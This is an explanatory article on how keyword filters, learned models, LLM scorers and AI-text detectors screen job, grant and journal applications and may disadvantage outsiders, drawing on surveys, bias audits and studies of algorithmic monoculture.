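# Outsider disadvantage when AI systems triage grant, journal and job applications

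## How applications are screened by machine, and who counts as an outsider

Employers, research funders, journals and academic conferences receive more applications than their staff can read closely, so they first sort them in a step called triage, which determines which applications get full human consideration. A screening tool is any software that scores, ranks, flags or rejects applications during triage. Some are keyword filters, and others use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, score and write documents. Critics worry that these tools shut out outsiders, meaning applicants who lack the credentials, affiliation, career path or style of English that past successful applicants usually had. Some vendors answer that software gives outsiders consideration they would never otherwise get.

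### One applicant, three queues

Suppose a self-taught engineer applies for a job, submits a paper to a conference and asks a public funder for a grant this year. She has no degree or university affiliation, English is her second language, and she spent eight months out of work looking after her father.

Job applications go through more software than grant applications or journal submissions. Many employers use a recruiting system that lets them set requirements, such as a bachelor's degree, and rejects everyone who fails one. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that almost half of the companies with such systems discarded applicants with a gap of more than six months in their work history, whatever the reason, before a recruiter saw their applications. The engineer can therefore be rejected either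 for her missing degree or for the gap caused by her father's illness. If she passes these filters, software ranks her against the other applicants on things like years of experience and keywords, and the employer may then ask her to play an online game or take an automated interview.

Even when a person reads her cover letter, its English may count against her. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a survey by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software. Of the 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland, 89% believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. This figure reflects only employers' suspicions, since nobody counted how many real candidates they had turned away for this reason.

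Her paper goes to an editor or programme chair, who can reject it before any peer reviewer sees it (a desk rejection). Software can inform that decision. An AI-text detector, which estimates whether an AI wrote a text, may flag her prose. An LLM reviewer, a language model used to score or review papers, may give the paper a low mark.

Software is less likely to reject a grant proposal than a journal submission or a job application. But a funder's software may well choose which experts assess the proposal, and one written in unfamiliar vocabulary is presumably harder to match with the right experts.

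### Five kinds of screening tool

The simplest screening tools are rule-based filters, which check each application against conditions the employer has written. Fuller and colleagues distinguish affirmative conditions (the applicant must have a certain certificate) from negative ones (the applicant must not have a criminal record or an employment gap). Anyone with access to the settings can read the rules, which is an advantage over the methods described below. But few people revisit them. For jobs that need some training but no degree, 72% of the employers surveyed reused the old job posting with little or no change, so requirements accumulate.

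A second kind of tool learns a rule from examples. Some vendors train a model on past decisions to predict whom recruiters would have picked. Others train it on current staff to predict who resembles them. If the examples are mostly graduates, and the data show who has a degree, the model can learn to favor graduates without being programmed to.

Assessment games and automated interviews collect new evidence instead of relying on a résumé. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the vendor pymetrics in which applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, trust and appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a model using game data from at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The model gives every applicant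 a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got that label. A model trained this way learns what separates the client's chosen employees from the vendor's general pool, which isn't quite the same as what makes someone good at the job. The game data don't include an applicant's degree or university, though. In a voice interview, however, the applicant's spoken English becomes part of the evidence.

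LLMs can score documents without any examples from the employer. The user supplies the application and the requirements of the job, journal or funding call, and asks for a score or a ranking. The model's preferences then come from its general training and the wording of the request. Because an LLM reads the whole document, it can give credit for an unusual career that the applicant explains well, which a keyword filter can't do. Its score can also change because of a school's name, the tone of a paragraph or a misplaced "a" or "the".

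Unlike the other tools, AI-text detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, not how good it is. The employer or editor decides what to conclude from that. A single product may combine several of these tools, so an applicant who is told that "AI" rejected her learns very little about how her application was screened.

### How common they are

Employer surveys produce very different results, mostly because they use different questions and different respondents. SHRM, an American association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, which reports that 39% of respondents' organisations used AI somewhere in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. SHRM did not weight the answers to match employers at large,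 and it gives the sample as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. "Recruiting" also includes tasks like scheduling interviews and placing job ads, so 27% is probably too high an estimate for AI triage, unless respondents forgot to count filters they were already using.

Resume Genius, which sells a résumé builder, got much higher figures by surveying hiring managers. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports on the company's survey of 1,000 US hiring managers. In that survey, 79% used AI somewhere in hiring, 35% used it to screen or rank candidates, and only 6% said it could advance or reject them with limited human review. In a later Resume Genius survey of 1,500 people, 87% used AI in hiring and 58% used it to screen or rank. The increase may partly reflect growth in AI use and partly a change in the sample, which now included other members of hiring teams.

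Automated interviews have also spread quickly. In the Greenhouse survey, 41% of employers in the UK and Ireland already used them, and 66% either used them or planned to within a year. In the US, about 63% of applicants had been interviewed by an AI, according to a Greenhouse figure reported by Axios (2026).

The best-known adoption figure is also the least reliable. Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) restates this as 90% using "AI screening tools". The number comes from a survey by Fuller and colleagues in early 2020, which found that 63% of employers across three countries, and 75% in the US, had the relevant kind of recruiting system. The 90% figure must describe only the employers with such a system, since it is higher than the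 share who had one. That makes the share about 70% of the US employers surveyed, and much of what their systems did was apply rules such as those about degrees and employment gaps.

Research funders have been far more cautious. DORA, an initiative for fairer research assessment, convened more than 40 funder representatives in March 2026. Most funders there prohibited AI in scientific triage, though several used it for administrative matching, such as pairing applications with assessors. Most also barred reviewers from pasting any part of an application into an AI system, to protect confidentiality. These policies could change. The UK's main public funder is releasing data on up to 2,000 proposals so that researchers can test whether generative AI could reduce the work of peer review, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. None of these surveys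 and meetings covered journals or conferences, or how many organisations run AI-text detectors, so the evidence on publishing has to come from individual venues.

### Why rising volume drives adoption

The case for screening tools rests mainly on the volume of applications. Perry (2026), in *Recruiter Productivity*, analysed 109 million applications for Ashby, another vendor of hiring software. Recruiters in the data now handle 291 applications per hire, compared with roughly 100 in early 2021. Over the same five years, the share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7–8% to 4.7% for business roles and 3.6% for technical ones. Recruiters still made 7.3 hires each in the first quarter of 2026, up from 4.5 in early 2023, and Perry credits AI-assisted review with part of the time saved. Ashby sells that feature, so the explanation calls for some caution, but the counts are hard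 to dispute.

Applicants' own software accounts for part of the rise in applications. The Star's *AI sludge has entered the job search* (2025) reported that applications on LinkedIn had risen more than 45% in a year, to 11,000 a minute, with chatbots inserting every keyword from the job description. Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so*, describes tools that cost about $20 and apply to every opening they can find. The average job ad on Greenhouse now draws around 254 applicants. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls the result a doom loop, in which employers filter harder because they can't tell serious applicants from automated ones, and rejected applicants respond by applying to more jobs. Some applicants also hide text in their résumés to influence an AI reader, which 25% of employers in Greenhouse's UK and Ireland survey had seen.

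This loop hurts outsiders most because they have neither a degree nor a famous employer, and screening for these is an easy way to narrow the pool when hundreds of applications look alike.

Research funders face the same pressure but so far use less automated screening. Applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants it funds halved, so an applicant's chance of success fell to little more than a quarter of what it was.

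### Four strands of outsider status

An applicant can be an outsider by credentials, affiliation, writing style or non-native English. All four apply to the engineer, but they often occur separately. Credentials are degrees, licences, job titles and an unbroken career. Affiliation is the name of the university, laboratory or employer behind the applicant. Writing style is how closely the prose follows the field's habits of tone, structure and vocabulary. Non-native English shows in grammar, word choice and, in an interview, accent. The last two are distinct, though easily confused. A native speaker can write in a style unfamiliar to journal editors, and someone working in a second language can write standard prose, especially after an LLM has polished it.

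All four overlap with characteristics that discrimination law protects. Non-native English is closely linked to national origin. A filter on career gaps uses only dates but screens out people who were ill or had a difficult pregnancy. Fuller and colleagues found that the workers employers overlook include immigrants, refugees, disabled people, people without traditional qualifications, and veterans, who may have the skill for a job without the civilian certificate.

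Outsider status overlaps with race but is not the same thing. A white American who taught himself to program is an outsider by credentials, and an audit for racial bias would not identify him. A Black graduate of a famous university, with a famous employer on her résumé, is an insider on all four strands but may still face racial bias.

Much of the evidence concerns names. A correspondence audit submits applications that are identical except for one feature and compares the outcomes. If that feature is a name that suggests the applicant's race, the degree, employers and prose stay fixed, so the test measures only the response to the name. A tool that deleted names before scoring would pass that test but could still reject every applicant without a degree. A racial gap in outcomes also doesn't show that a tool responds to names, because a degree filter will produce such a gap where a smaller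 share of one racial group holds degrees, even though swapping names changes nothing.

### Selection rate, impact ratio and false positive rate

A group's selection rate is the share of its applications that pass a screening stage. Suppose 200 people with degrees apply for a job and 120 pass, while 50 people without degrees apply and 18 pass. The selection rates are 60% and 36%.

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here it is 36/60, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment discrimination practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The rule is meant for groups such as races and sexes, but the ratio can be calculated for any group, including people without degrees.

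A low ratio can arise by chance when there are few applicants, so Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap between the two rates to be statistically significant, meaning at least 1.96 times its standard error. In the example the gap is about 3 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. If only 12 of 20 applicants in one group and 2 of 5 in the other had passed, the ratio would still be low, at 0.67, but the gap would be just 0.8 standard errors, and an auditor could conclude almost nothing from it.

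AI-text detectors need a different measure, the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly labels as AI-written. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 human-written cover letters, 800 from native speakers and 200 from non-native speakers. If it flags 8 letters from the first group and 12 from the second, its overall false positive rate is 2%, but the rate is 1% for native speakers and 6% for non-native speakers. The share of flags that are wrong can also be much higher than the false positive rate. If the detector also checks 100 AI-written letters and catches 90, it has flagged 110 letters in total, and 20 of them, nearly one in five, were written by humans.

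### The comparison with human screening

None of these measures shows whether an outsider would do better without the tool. If recruiters reading the same applications by hand had passed 60% of the graduates and 30% of the rest, their impact ratio would be 0.5. The tool, at 0.6, fails the four-fifths rule but still disadvantages people without degrees less than the recruiters did. Every screening method falls short of a perfect judge, so comparing them with one can't help anyone choose between them. Human readers are also influenced by famous names and have language biases of their own.

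AI screening should also be compared with the human review applicants would realistically get. Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average. At five minutes each, one person would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them all. In practice, a person would skim the engineer's application or not read it at all. Ophir Samson, who runs voice AI at Greenhouse, argues that most applicants never had the chance to talk to a human. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but he is right, given the interview rates above.

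Human and machine screening are also hard to separate, since people choose the filters, but software applies them more consistently. A recruiter who likes degrees may make an exception for a striking cover letter, but a filter never does. Among employers with recruiting systems, 88% told Fuller and colleagues that their systems screened out qualified candidates for high-skilled jobs who didn't match the exact criteria.

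Earlier research is split on whether algorithms or people treat outsiders better. Bommasani and colleagues cite work in which following an algorithm's recommendations brought in more non-traditional or better applicants, and other work in which people advised by an algorithm discriminated more than people judging alone. Settling the question for a given tool requires measuring its validity, meaning how well its choices track the quality it should measure, and doing the same for the people it replaced. Few employers seem able to do this. In SHRM's survey, 56% said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

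## Why a screening tool could penalise outsiders in theory

Screening tools can put outsiders at a disadvantage even when nobody intends it and the software works as designed. A tool may copy the choices of past recruiters, or have weaker evidence about unusual applicants than about conventional ones. Many employers may use the same tool, so an applicant who scores low with one scores low with all of them. AI-written applications may also make good prose so common that screeners go back to relying on credentials. Each explanation can be tested, and most of them apply to human recruiters too.

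### Learning from past winners

In supervised learning, a tool learns from past examples, and the applications it scores highly depend heavily on which outcome the vendor trains it to predict.

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 with degrees and 200 without. Its recruiters interviewed 240 of the graduates (30%) and 10 of the others (5%), then hired 24 graduates and one non-graduate. A model trained to predict who got an interview will rate graduates six times as likely to get one. A model trained to predict who got a job will produce the same ratio (3% against 0.5%) if applicants who weren't interviewed are counted as failures. But one in ten interviewees in each group got the job, so a model trained only on interviewed applicants would have no basis for favouring graduates.

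*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) warns that models trained on past examples may favour groups with proven track records and keep non-traditional applicants from getting even a first interview. An earlier version (2024) says it is common to predict who will be interviewed and to count applicants who were not interviewed as failures. It objects that both practices confuse a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. It also mentions an audit of one résumé-screening model whose two most favoured characteristics were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

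Training only on interviewed applicants is better, but it leaves the model with very little information about outsiders. In the example, it has ten non-graduates to learn from, and one more hire would have doubled their success rate. Those ten probably had something unusual that persuaded a recruiter to overlook the missing degree, so they may not represent the other 190. If the tool passes few outsiders once it is in use, the employer collects few new results that could correct it.

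If this mechanism matters, adding a degree to an otherwise identical application should raise its score, and the increase should be larger in tools trained on recruiters' choices than in tools trained on job performance. Graduates may be better at some jobs, so to show that the tool is wrong, a researcher would also need evidence that the rejected outsiders would have done as well as the insiders who passed.

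### Weaker evidence about unusual applicants

A tool can also disadvantage outsiders without copying anyone's preferences, because it has less reliable evidence about them. A degree from a familiar university is informative to a model whose training data includes thousands of people with the same degree. Eight years of self-directed programming projects may be just as impressive, but the model has little to compare them with.

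Suppose that true quality averages 50 among both insiders and outsiders, with a standard deviation of 10. The tool sees only a score, which is true quality plus random error, and the error has a standard deviation of 5 for insiders and 15 for outsiders. One insider and one outsider both score 70. The best estimate of each applicant's quality lies somewhere between the score and the average, and it lies closer to the average when the score is less reliable. If quality and error both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the formula is:

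estimate = 50 + (score − 50) × 10² / (10² + error²)

For the insider, the fraction is 100/125, or 0.8, so the estimate is 66. For the outsider, it is 100/325, or about 0.31, so the estimate is about 56. A cutoff of 60 therefore passes the insider and rejects the outsider, although both got the same score.

An insider needs a score of 62.5 to reach the cutoff, and an outsider needs 82.5. About 13% of insiders and fewer than 4% of outsiders will reach it, an impact ratio of 0.27, even though 16% of each group really are above 60. The calculation contains no mistake, and an employer with one vacancy and no other information should prefer the insider.

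The effect depends on a high cutoff. If both applicants had scored 35 and the cutoff were 40, the insider's estimate would be 38 and the outsider's about 45, so only the insider would fail. Under this mechanism, outsiders should therefore suffer most where few applicants pass, and may even benefit where most do. Better evidence, such as a work sample, should also raise their selection rate at a selective employer. The mechanism applies only to tools (or recruiters) that discount unreliable evidence, since a tool that ranked applicants by raw score would treat two applicants who both scored 70 alike.

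An employer that hires regularly has a reason to depart from the best estimate. Interviewing the outsider can help show whether people like her are better than their scores suggest, which would improve later decisions. Computer scientists call this exploration, and call choosing whoever looks best on present evidence exploitation. One way to explore is to add a bonus for uncertainty. After the tool has taken the score into account, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 4.5 for the insider and 8.3 for the outsider. Adding one standard deviation to each estimate gives about 70.5 for the insider and 64.5 for the outsider, so both pass. The outsider's expected quality is still 56, but there is nearly a one-in-three chance that she is above 60, and the employer uses the interview to find out.

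### A test of exploration on real résumés

Li and colleagues tested this idea using records of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The applications date from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and only about one in ten of the people they interviewed joined the company.

The researchers trained a conventional supervised model on the results of interviews before 2018, and built a second model that added an exploration bonus to the same predictions. Each model then selected applicants from the roughly 40,000 later applications, choosing as many to interview as the recruiters had chosen. After every 100 applications, the researchers updated both models with any new results. The bonus was 1.96 standard deviations, about twice the one in the example above. It was largest for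 applicants who were far from average, especially on characteristics that varied little in the training data.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Women's share | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The conventional model was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. So a tool can be more accurate than the people it replaces and still select a narrower range of applicants. The exploration model kept most of the improvement in hiring while selecting far more Black and Hispanic applicants for interview.

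The hiring figures for the two models are estimates, because nobody knows whether the company would have hired people it never interviewed. The researchers inferred those results from interviewed applicants with similar details. This method would overstate the models' performance if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data missed, so the researchers also compared strict and lenient screeners, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. The strict screeners' picks did no better in interviews, which suggests that the recruiters weren't noticing much that the data left out. Among interviewed applicants, both models' scores predicted who would be hired, but the recruiters' preferences did not.

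The study has other limits. It is a reconstruction from archives, and no company ran the exploration model on live applicants. It measures quality by whether the company hired someone, so any bias among interviewers carries over into the measure. In the training data, only 296 applicants had job performance ratings.

The study also focuses on race and gender, so it offers less evidence about outsider status. Every job required a bachelor's degree, so the self-taught engineer would have had no chance with any of the three methods. One result suggests that exploration could help people with unusual careers. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploration model, the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24% to 14%, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. *Hiring as Exploration* explains that most applicants were Asian, so the model had treated Asian applicants as typical.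 Without that demographic information, it gave them larger bonuses for their less common education and work histories. But the researchers found no reports of employers using exploration in hiring, so any such benefit is still hypothetical.

### When many employers share a tool

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Its most obvious danger for applicants is systemic rejection, which means being rejected everywhere they applied.

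Suppose five employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If all five use one tool with the same settings, the chance is 40%. Sharing the tool concentrates the rejections on the same people, although the average applicant still gets two rejections and three passes. If each employer rejects 60% of outsiders, all five would reject about 8% of outsiders when deciding independently and 60% when sharing a decision.

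Real employers fall between these extremes. Human recruiters aren't fully independent, since many favour the same universities, and one vendor may build different models for different clients. Even so, Bommasani and colleagues found more systemic rejection among one vendor's applicants than chance would produce.

Sharing a tool can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

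The firm that hires first does better with the algorithm. But if both firms use it, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get the evaluator's first choice whenever the two rankings had different people at the top. The evaluator's first choice can be better than the algorithm's second choice because the evaluator makes different errors. If the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the evaluators, losing this second opinion can outweigh the gain in accuracy.

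Neither firm can fix this by giving up the algorithm on its own. A firm that did so would choose less accurately when hiring first, and when hiring second it would face a competitor that had more often taken the best candidate. Both firms therefore use the algorithm, and both do worse than if neither had it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow everyone's journey.

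How much harm a shared algorithm does depends on the assumptions. In one example with three candidates, the two firms' hires are worth about 4% less in total than if both had used human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected value falls only from about 0.552 to 0.551. In some constructed cases, the loss is large enough to turn a positive total negative. But under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm, and under another, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor. If the algorithm is far more accurate than the human evaluators, both firms gain from using it.

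The more recent *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the welfare loss in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. But a small total loss can still include a large loss for particular people. If every employer wrongly rejects the engineer and hires someone almost as good, she loses her career even though the employers lose very little.

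Some philosophers therefore judge monoculture by its effect on individuals. They argue that one employer with an arbitrary rule, such as interviewing only people with short surnames, would be foolish but wouldn't wrong the people it excluded, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. (Rejecting someone for her race does wrong her, but not because it is arbitrary.) If most employers in a field applied the same rule, though, they would shut people out of a large part of working life, and that would need a justification. There is none when a tool rejects people because of an accidental pattern in its training data, and even an accurate tool may not be justified if it benefits only employers.

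The premise about arbitrary rules seems easier to accept for a private employer than for a public research funder, which has a duty to spend taxpayers' money well. But the argument covers a problem that checks on group averages would miss, since a tool could pass the same share of every racial group and still reject the same few individuals everywhere it is used. Having several vendors may not help if they all train their tools on similar data.

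The proposed remedy is to keep several models that are about equally accurate and pick one at random for each decision. If one model wrongly rejects Alice and another wrongly rejects Juan, both will then pass at some employers. Employers would lose little accuracy, but outsiders would benefit only if some of the models scored them highly. If training on past hires had led every model to score graduates higher, the engineer would get a low score each time.

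The monoculture explanation predicts that, even among equally qualified applicants, someone rejected by one employer is more likely to be rejected by another when the two employers share a tool or training data than when they don't. The right baseline is the overlap between human recruiters' decisions, which may well be higher than the 1% in the example.

### When good writing becomes cheap

Employers have long used cover letters as what economists call a signal. Tailoring a letter to the job takes effort. If capable applicants find that effort easier or more worthwhile, a tailored letter is evidence of ability even when the job involves no writing. LLMs weaken this evidence by letting anyone produce one in seconds.

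The earlier example shows why this could hurt outsiders in particular. Suppose the outsider's score of 70 came from her cover letter, and LLMs have raised the error in such scores from 15 to 30. Her estimated quality falls from about 56 to 52. An insider whose score is based on a degree and a famous employer keeps his estimate of 66.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace, between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants submit a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score about 1.6 million of the proposals, including all those from before ChatGPT's release and about 39% of the later ones. The score depended mainly on how closely a proposal responded to the job description. They then estimated how much the score mattered to employers.

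Before ChatGPT's release, improving a proposal by one standard deviation raised an applicant's chances as much as cutting her price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the equivalent price cut had fallen to $14.85. Over the same period, the price cut equivalent to a one-standard-deviation improvement in reputation on the platform rose from $27.96 to $46.24. These figures cover only applications that employers seem to have considered.

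This is the pattern the theory predicts, though LLMs may not be the only cause. Applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, which gives employers another reason to look for shortcuts. Reputation on the platform isn't quite a credential, because it mostly reflects past work there. But newcomers have no reputation there, and 84% of applicants in the later period had never won a job on the platform.

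Before ChatGPT, employers favoured applicants who tailored their applications to the job. A separate score that combined clear English, professional tone, relevant skills and experience had no statistically significant effect on whom they chose. A newcomer with imperfect English could therefore stand out by reading the job description carefully and responding to it, but LLMs have weakened that signal.

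Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Applicants' visible characteristics, including reputation, were a poor substitute for proposals because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The simulation is extreme because employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

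Something similar may be happening in science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review). It used software to estimate which abstracts had involved an LLM, and measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

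Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions. They did not test whether editors have started doing this. Their results also support the opposite prediction, that LLMs help outsiders by making it easier to write well in a second language. After researchers started using LLMs, those with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43.0% and 89.3% more papers, depending on the preprint archive. The increase was between 23.7% and 46.2% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

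Those numbers call for caution because names and institutions are a rough guide to someone's first language, the detection software makes mistakes, and researchers may take up LLMs just when they have more to publish. Posting more papers also doesn't necessarily mean getting more of them past an editor. But the language gap seems to be narrowing. *Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) classified over a million authors as native or non-native English speakers and found that LLMs had reduced the difference in vocabulary variety between the two groups.

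More standard English may help or hurt at triage, depending on who or what reads it. An LLM reviewer that prefers LLM-like prose would score it higher, but an AI-text detector might flag it.

Both predictions can be right because they concern different kinds of outsider. A chemist at a well-known university in Seoul who writes in her second language should gain when polished English becomes easy to produce, because editors who stop trusting prose can still rely on her affiliation. A self-taught native speaker has little to gain from better English and may lose his best evidence of ability, his writing. The engineer, who is an outsider in both ways, could gain or lose overall. A useful test would therefore measure the effects of language and credentials separately, and check whether the penalty for non-native English shrinks while the penalty for a missing degree or affiliation grows.

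## Résumé tests that change the applicant's name, school or career path

Correspondence audits change one feature of a résumé at a time, so they can separate the effect of a missing degree from that of a foreign name. Economists developed them to test human recruiters, who may notice the same résumé arriving twice. They are easier to run on LLMs, which can process each request without access to earlier ones.

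### How an audit works

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a recorded interview. They transcribed the interviews and removed names, pronouns, colleges and other clues to race or gender, such as a mention of a husband. They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, using names that strongly suggest each group. To check that the names signaled the intended race and gender, they had the models predict both for each invented applicant, and accuracy was above 90% in most cases.

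Finally, they gave each version to eight LLMs along with the job description, asked for a hiring score from 1 to 5, and compared the averages. The models scored women moderately higher than men, and generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

Among the real applicants, GPT-3.5 passed white applicants more often than Black or Hispanic ones with a cutoff of 4, but less often with a cutoff of 5. Either gap could have come from chance or from differences in experience, so these results could not show whether race affected the scores. In the audit, all eight versions of an application describe the same experience, so a consistent gap between versions must come from the details the researchers changed.

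A tool that passes a name audit may still infer an applicant's background from the rest of the résumé. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave LLMs résumés that had no names and all listed the same language. The models identified applicants' ethnic background about 76% of the time from their hobbies and community work alone. However, the average screening scores of minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

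Audits for racial bias may also remove the evidence that matters most for outsiders. Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college with one of three similarly ranked Texas universities, so that the college couldn't reveal race. That was sensible for their purpose, but their results can't show whether having attended a famous university helps an applicant.

If a score changes with the applicant's race, the tool has made a mistake, but a change with an outsider feature such as her degree is harder to interpret because the degree may provide real information about her ability.

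### Results on names

In the best-known of these studies, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports that white-associated names ranked higher than Black-associated names in 85% of the tests. That figure doesn't measure how large the difference was.

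More recent audits of chat models have produced very different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 LLMs released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model read 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name, and decided whether each applicant should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, selected applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters found a similar gap, about 2 points, when they sent some 83,000 applications to large American employers.

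Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

Most of these gaps are small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. The largest racial gap, in Llama 3.1 8B, gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which passed roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79, just below the rule's 0.8 threshold. The same percentage-point gap lowers the ratio more when a tool passes fewer applicants. If Claude 3 Haiku had passed 90% of applicants overall, the ratio would have been 0.94.

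*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports very small race and gender effects in three current models, even with weaker candidates, looser prompts and talk of "culture fit" meant to provoke bias. Together, these audits give little reason to think that current LLMs reproduce the old penalty for Black names, but they don't rule it out for a particular product or show that the models treat outsiders fairly.

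### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model explains only part of the disagreement, because studies of the same model, GPT-3.5, also reached different results. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured white names, Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured minority applicants, and Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) found almost no racial effect in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*. The teams may have used different versions of the model, but they also gave it different documents and asked different questions. The shift Gao and colleagues report between model generations also depends on a single 2023 model.

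Asking a model to choose between applicants can produce a gap that scoring them separately would not, because a preference too slight to change a score much can still decide between similar applicants. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 LLMs pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. When they scored the same CVs one at a time, the difference was negligible.

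The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favoured that position. Rozado's design stops the order from distorting the gender result, but order can still affect the answer when an employer pastes in two CVs and asks for the better one.

Chen and Xiao found that forbidding ties could make models appear to discriminate severely. When models had to pick a winner, the impact ratio measured against Anglo applicants was 0.39. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious because the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first and also preferred résumés with an extra section. This is a fair criticism of the audit method, but an employer with one interview slot left also has to pick a winner, so an applicant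 could still miss out on an interview because of an arbitrary preference.

The same model can also favour different groups in different tasks. GPT-4o-mini passed women more often than men in Gao and colleagues' audit. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), it estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male version of a résumé. All five models in that study estimated higher salaries for men, by 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from the adjectives, since the male résumés used words like "decisive" and the female ones used words like "empathetic".

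Realistic details in the prompt can also lead to bias. Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10%. Interview rates then favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points. *Minimal But Conditional* found much smaller differences under similar conditions, so realistic details don't always have this effect. An employer would have to test its own model with its own prompt and job descriptions to know whether the results are biased.

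### University prestige

Iso and colleagues ran one of the larger audits of how an applicant's university affects LLM ratings. They took 400 pairs of real résumés and job descriptions across 40 occupational groups and made 80 versions of each, changing the name and the university. The universities were Ivy League schools such as Harvard, historically Black colleges, women's colleges, and lesser-known institutions such as the University of Central Arkansas. Twelve LLMs rated how well each résumé matched the job, from 1 to 10.

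The type of university affected ratings in more occupations than race or gender did. It had an effect in 20% of occupations with Llama 3 and 40% with the newer Llama 3.1. Iso and colleagues conclude that bias about education persists even as bias about race and gender declines.

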